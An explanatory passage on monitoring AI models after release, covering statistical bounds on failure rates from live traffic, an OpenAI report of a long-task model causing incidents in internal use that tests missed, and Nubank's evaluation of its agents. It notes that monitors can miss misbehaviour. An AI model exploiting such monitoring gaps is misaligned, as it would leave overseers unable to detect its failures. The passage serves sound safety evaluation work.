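Developers can keep testing a model on real traffic after they release it. This traffic is a sample from the distribution that matters, contains no artificial cues, and can be far larger than any test.

Suppose a service that receives a billion requests a day first sends 1% of a day's requests, or 10 million, to a new model. If one request in 100,000 fails, there will be about 100 failures that day, and a monitor that detects half of all failures will find about 50. If the monitor finds none, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 0.6 per million, or about 600 failures in a full day's traffic. This calculation depends on the monitor's detection rate, which the developer has to measure separately, for example by planting failures.

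A team that checks the results every week and can make its claim in any week has many chances to be wrong. To keep the total error probability below 5%, it can allow 2.5% in the first week, 1.25% in the second, and so on. If the developer updates the model, the team has to start its count again, because the old version's passes don't show how the new version behaves.

Monitoring can also uncover failures that nobody thought to test for. In July 2026, OpenAI described a model for long tasks that, during limited internal use, caused incidents its pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused that use and built new tests from the incidents. Versions of the model that did better on these tests also behaved more safely once in use.

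*Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the bank Nubank combines simulated and live evidence to evaluate its customer service agents. The bank first runs batches of 100 simulated conversations in under ten minutes. These catch problems such as failed tool calls before customers see them. The bank then bases its deployment decisions on live results.

Live data also has weaknesses. OpenAI notes that monitors can miss misbehavior, that changes in users and tasks make models hard to compare, and that when a safeguard blocks an action, developers can't see what the model would have done next. Monitoring also finds a failure only after it has happened. A developer can accept this for a clumsy answer and fix the problem in the next version. But evidence about a failure that could kill people has to come before release, from tests designed to cause it and from checks on the safeguards meant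 to stop it.
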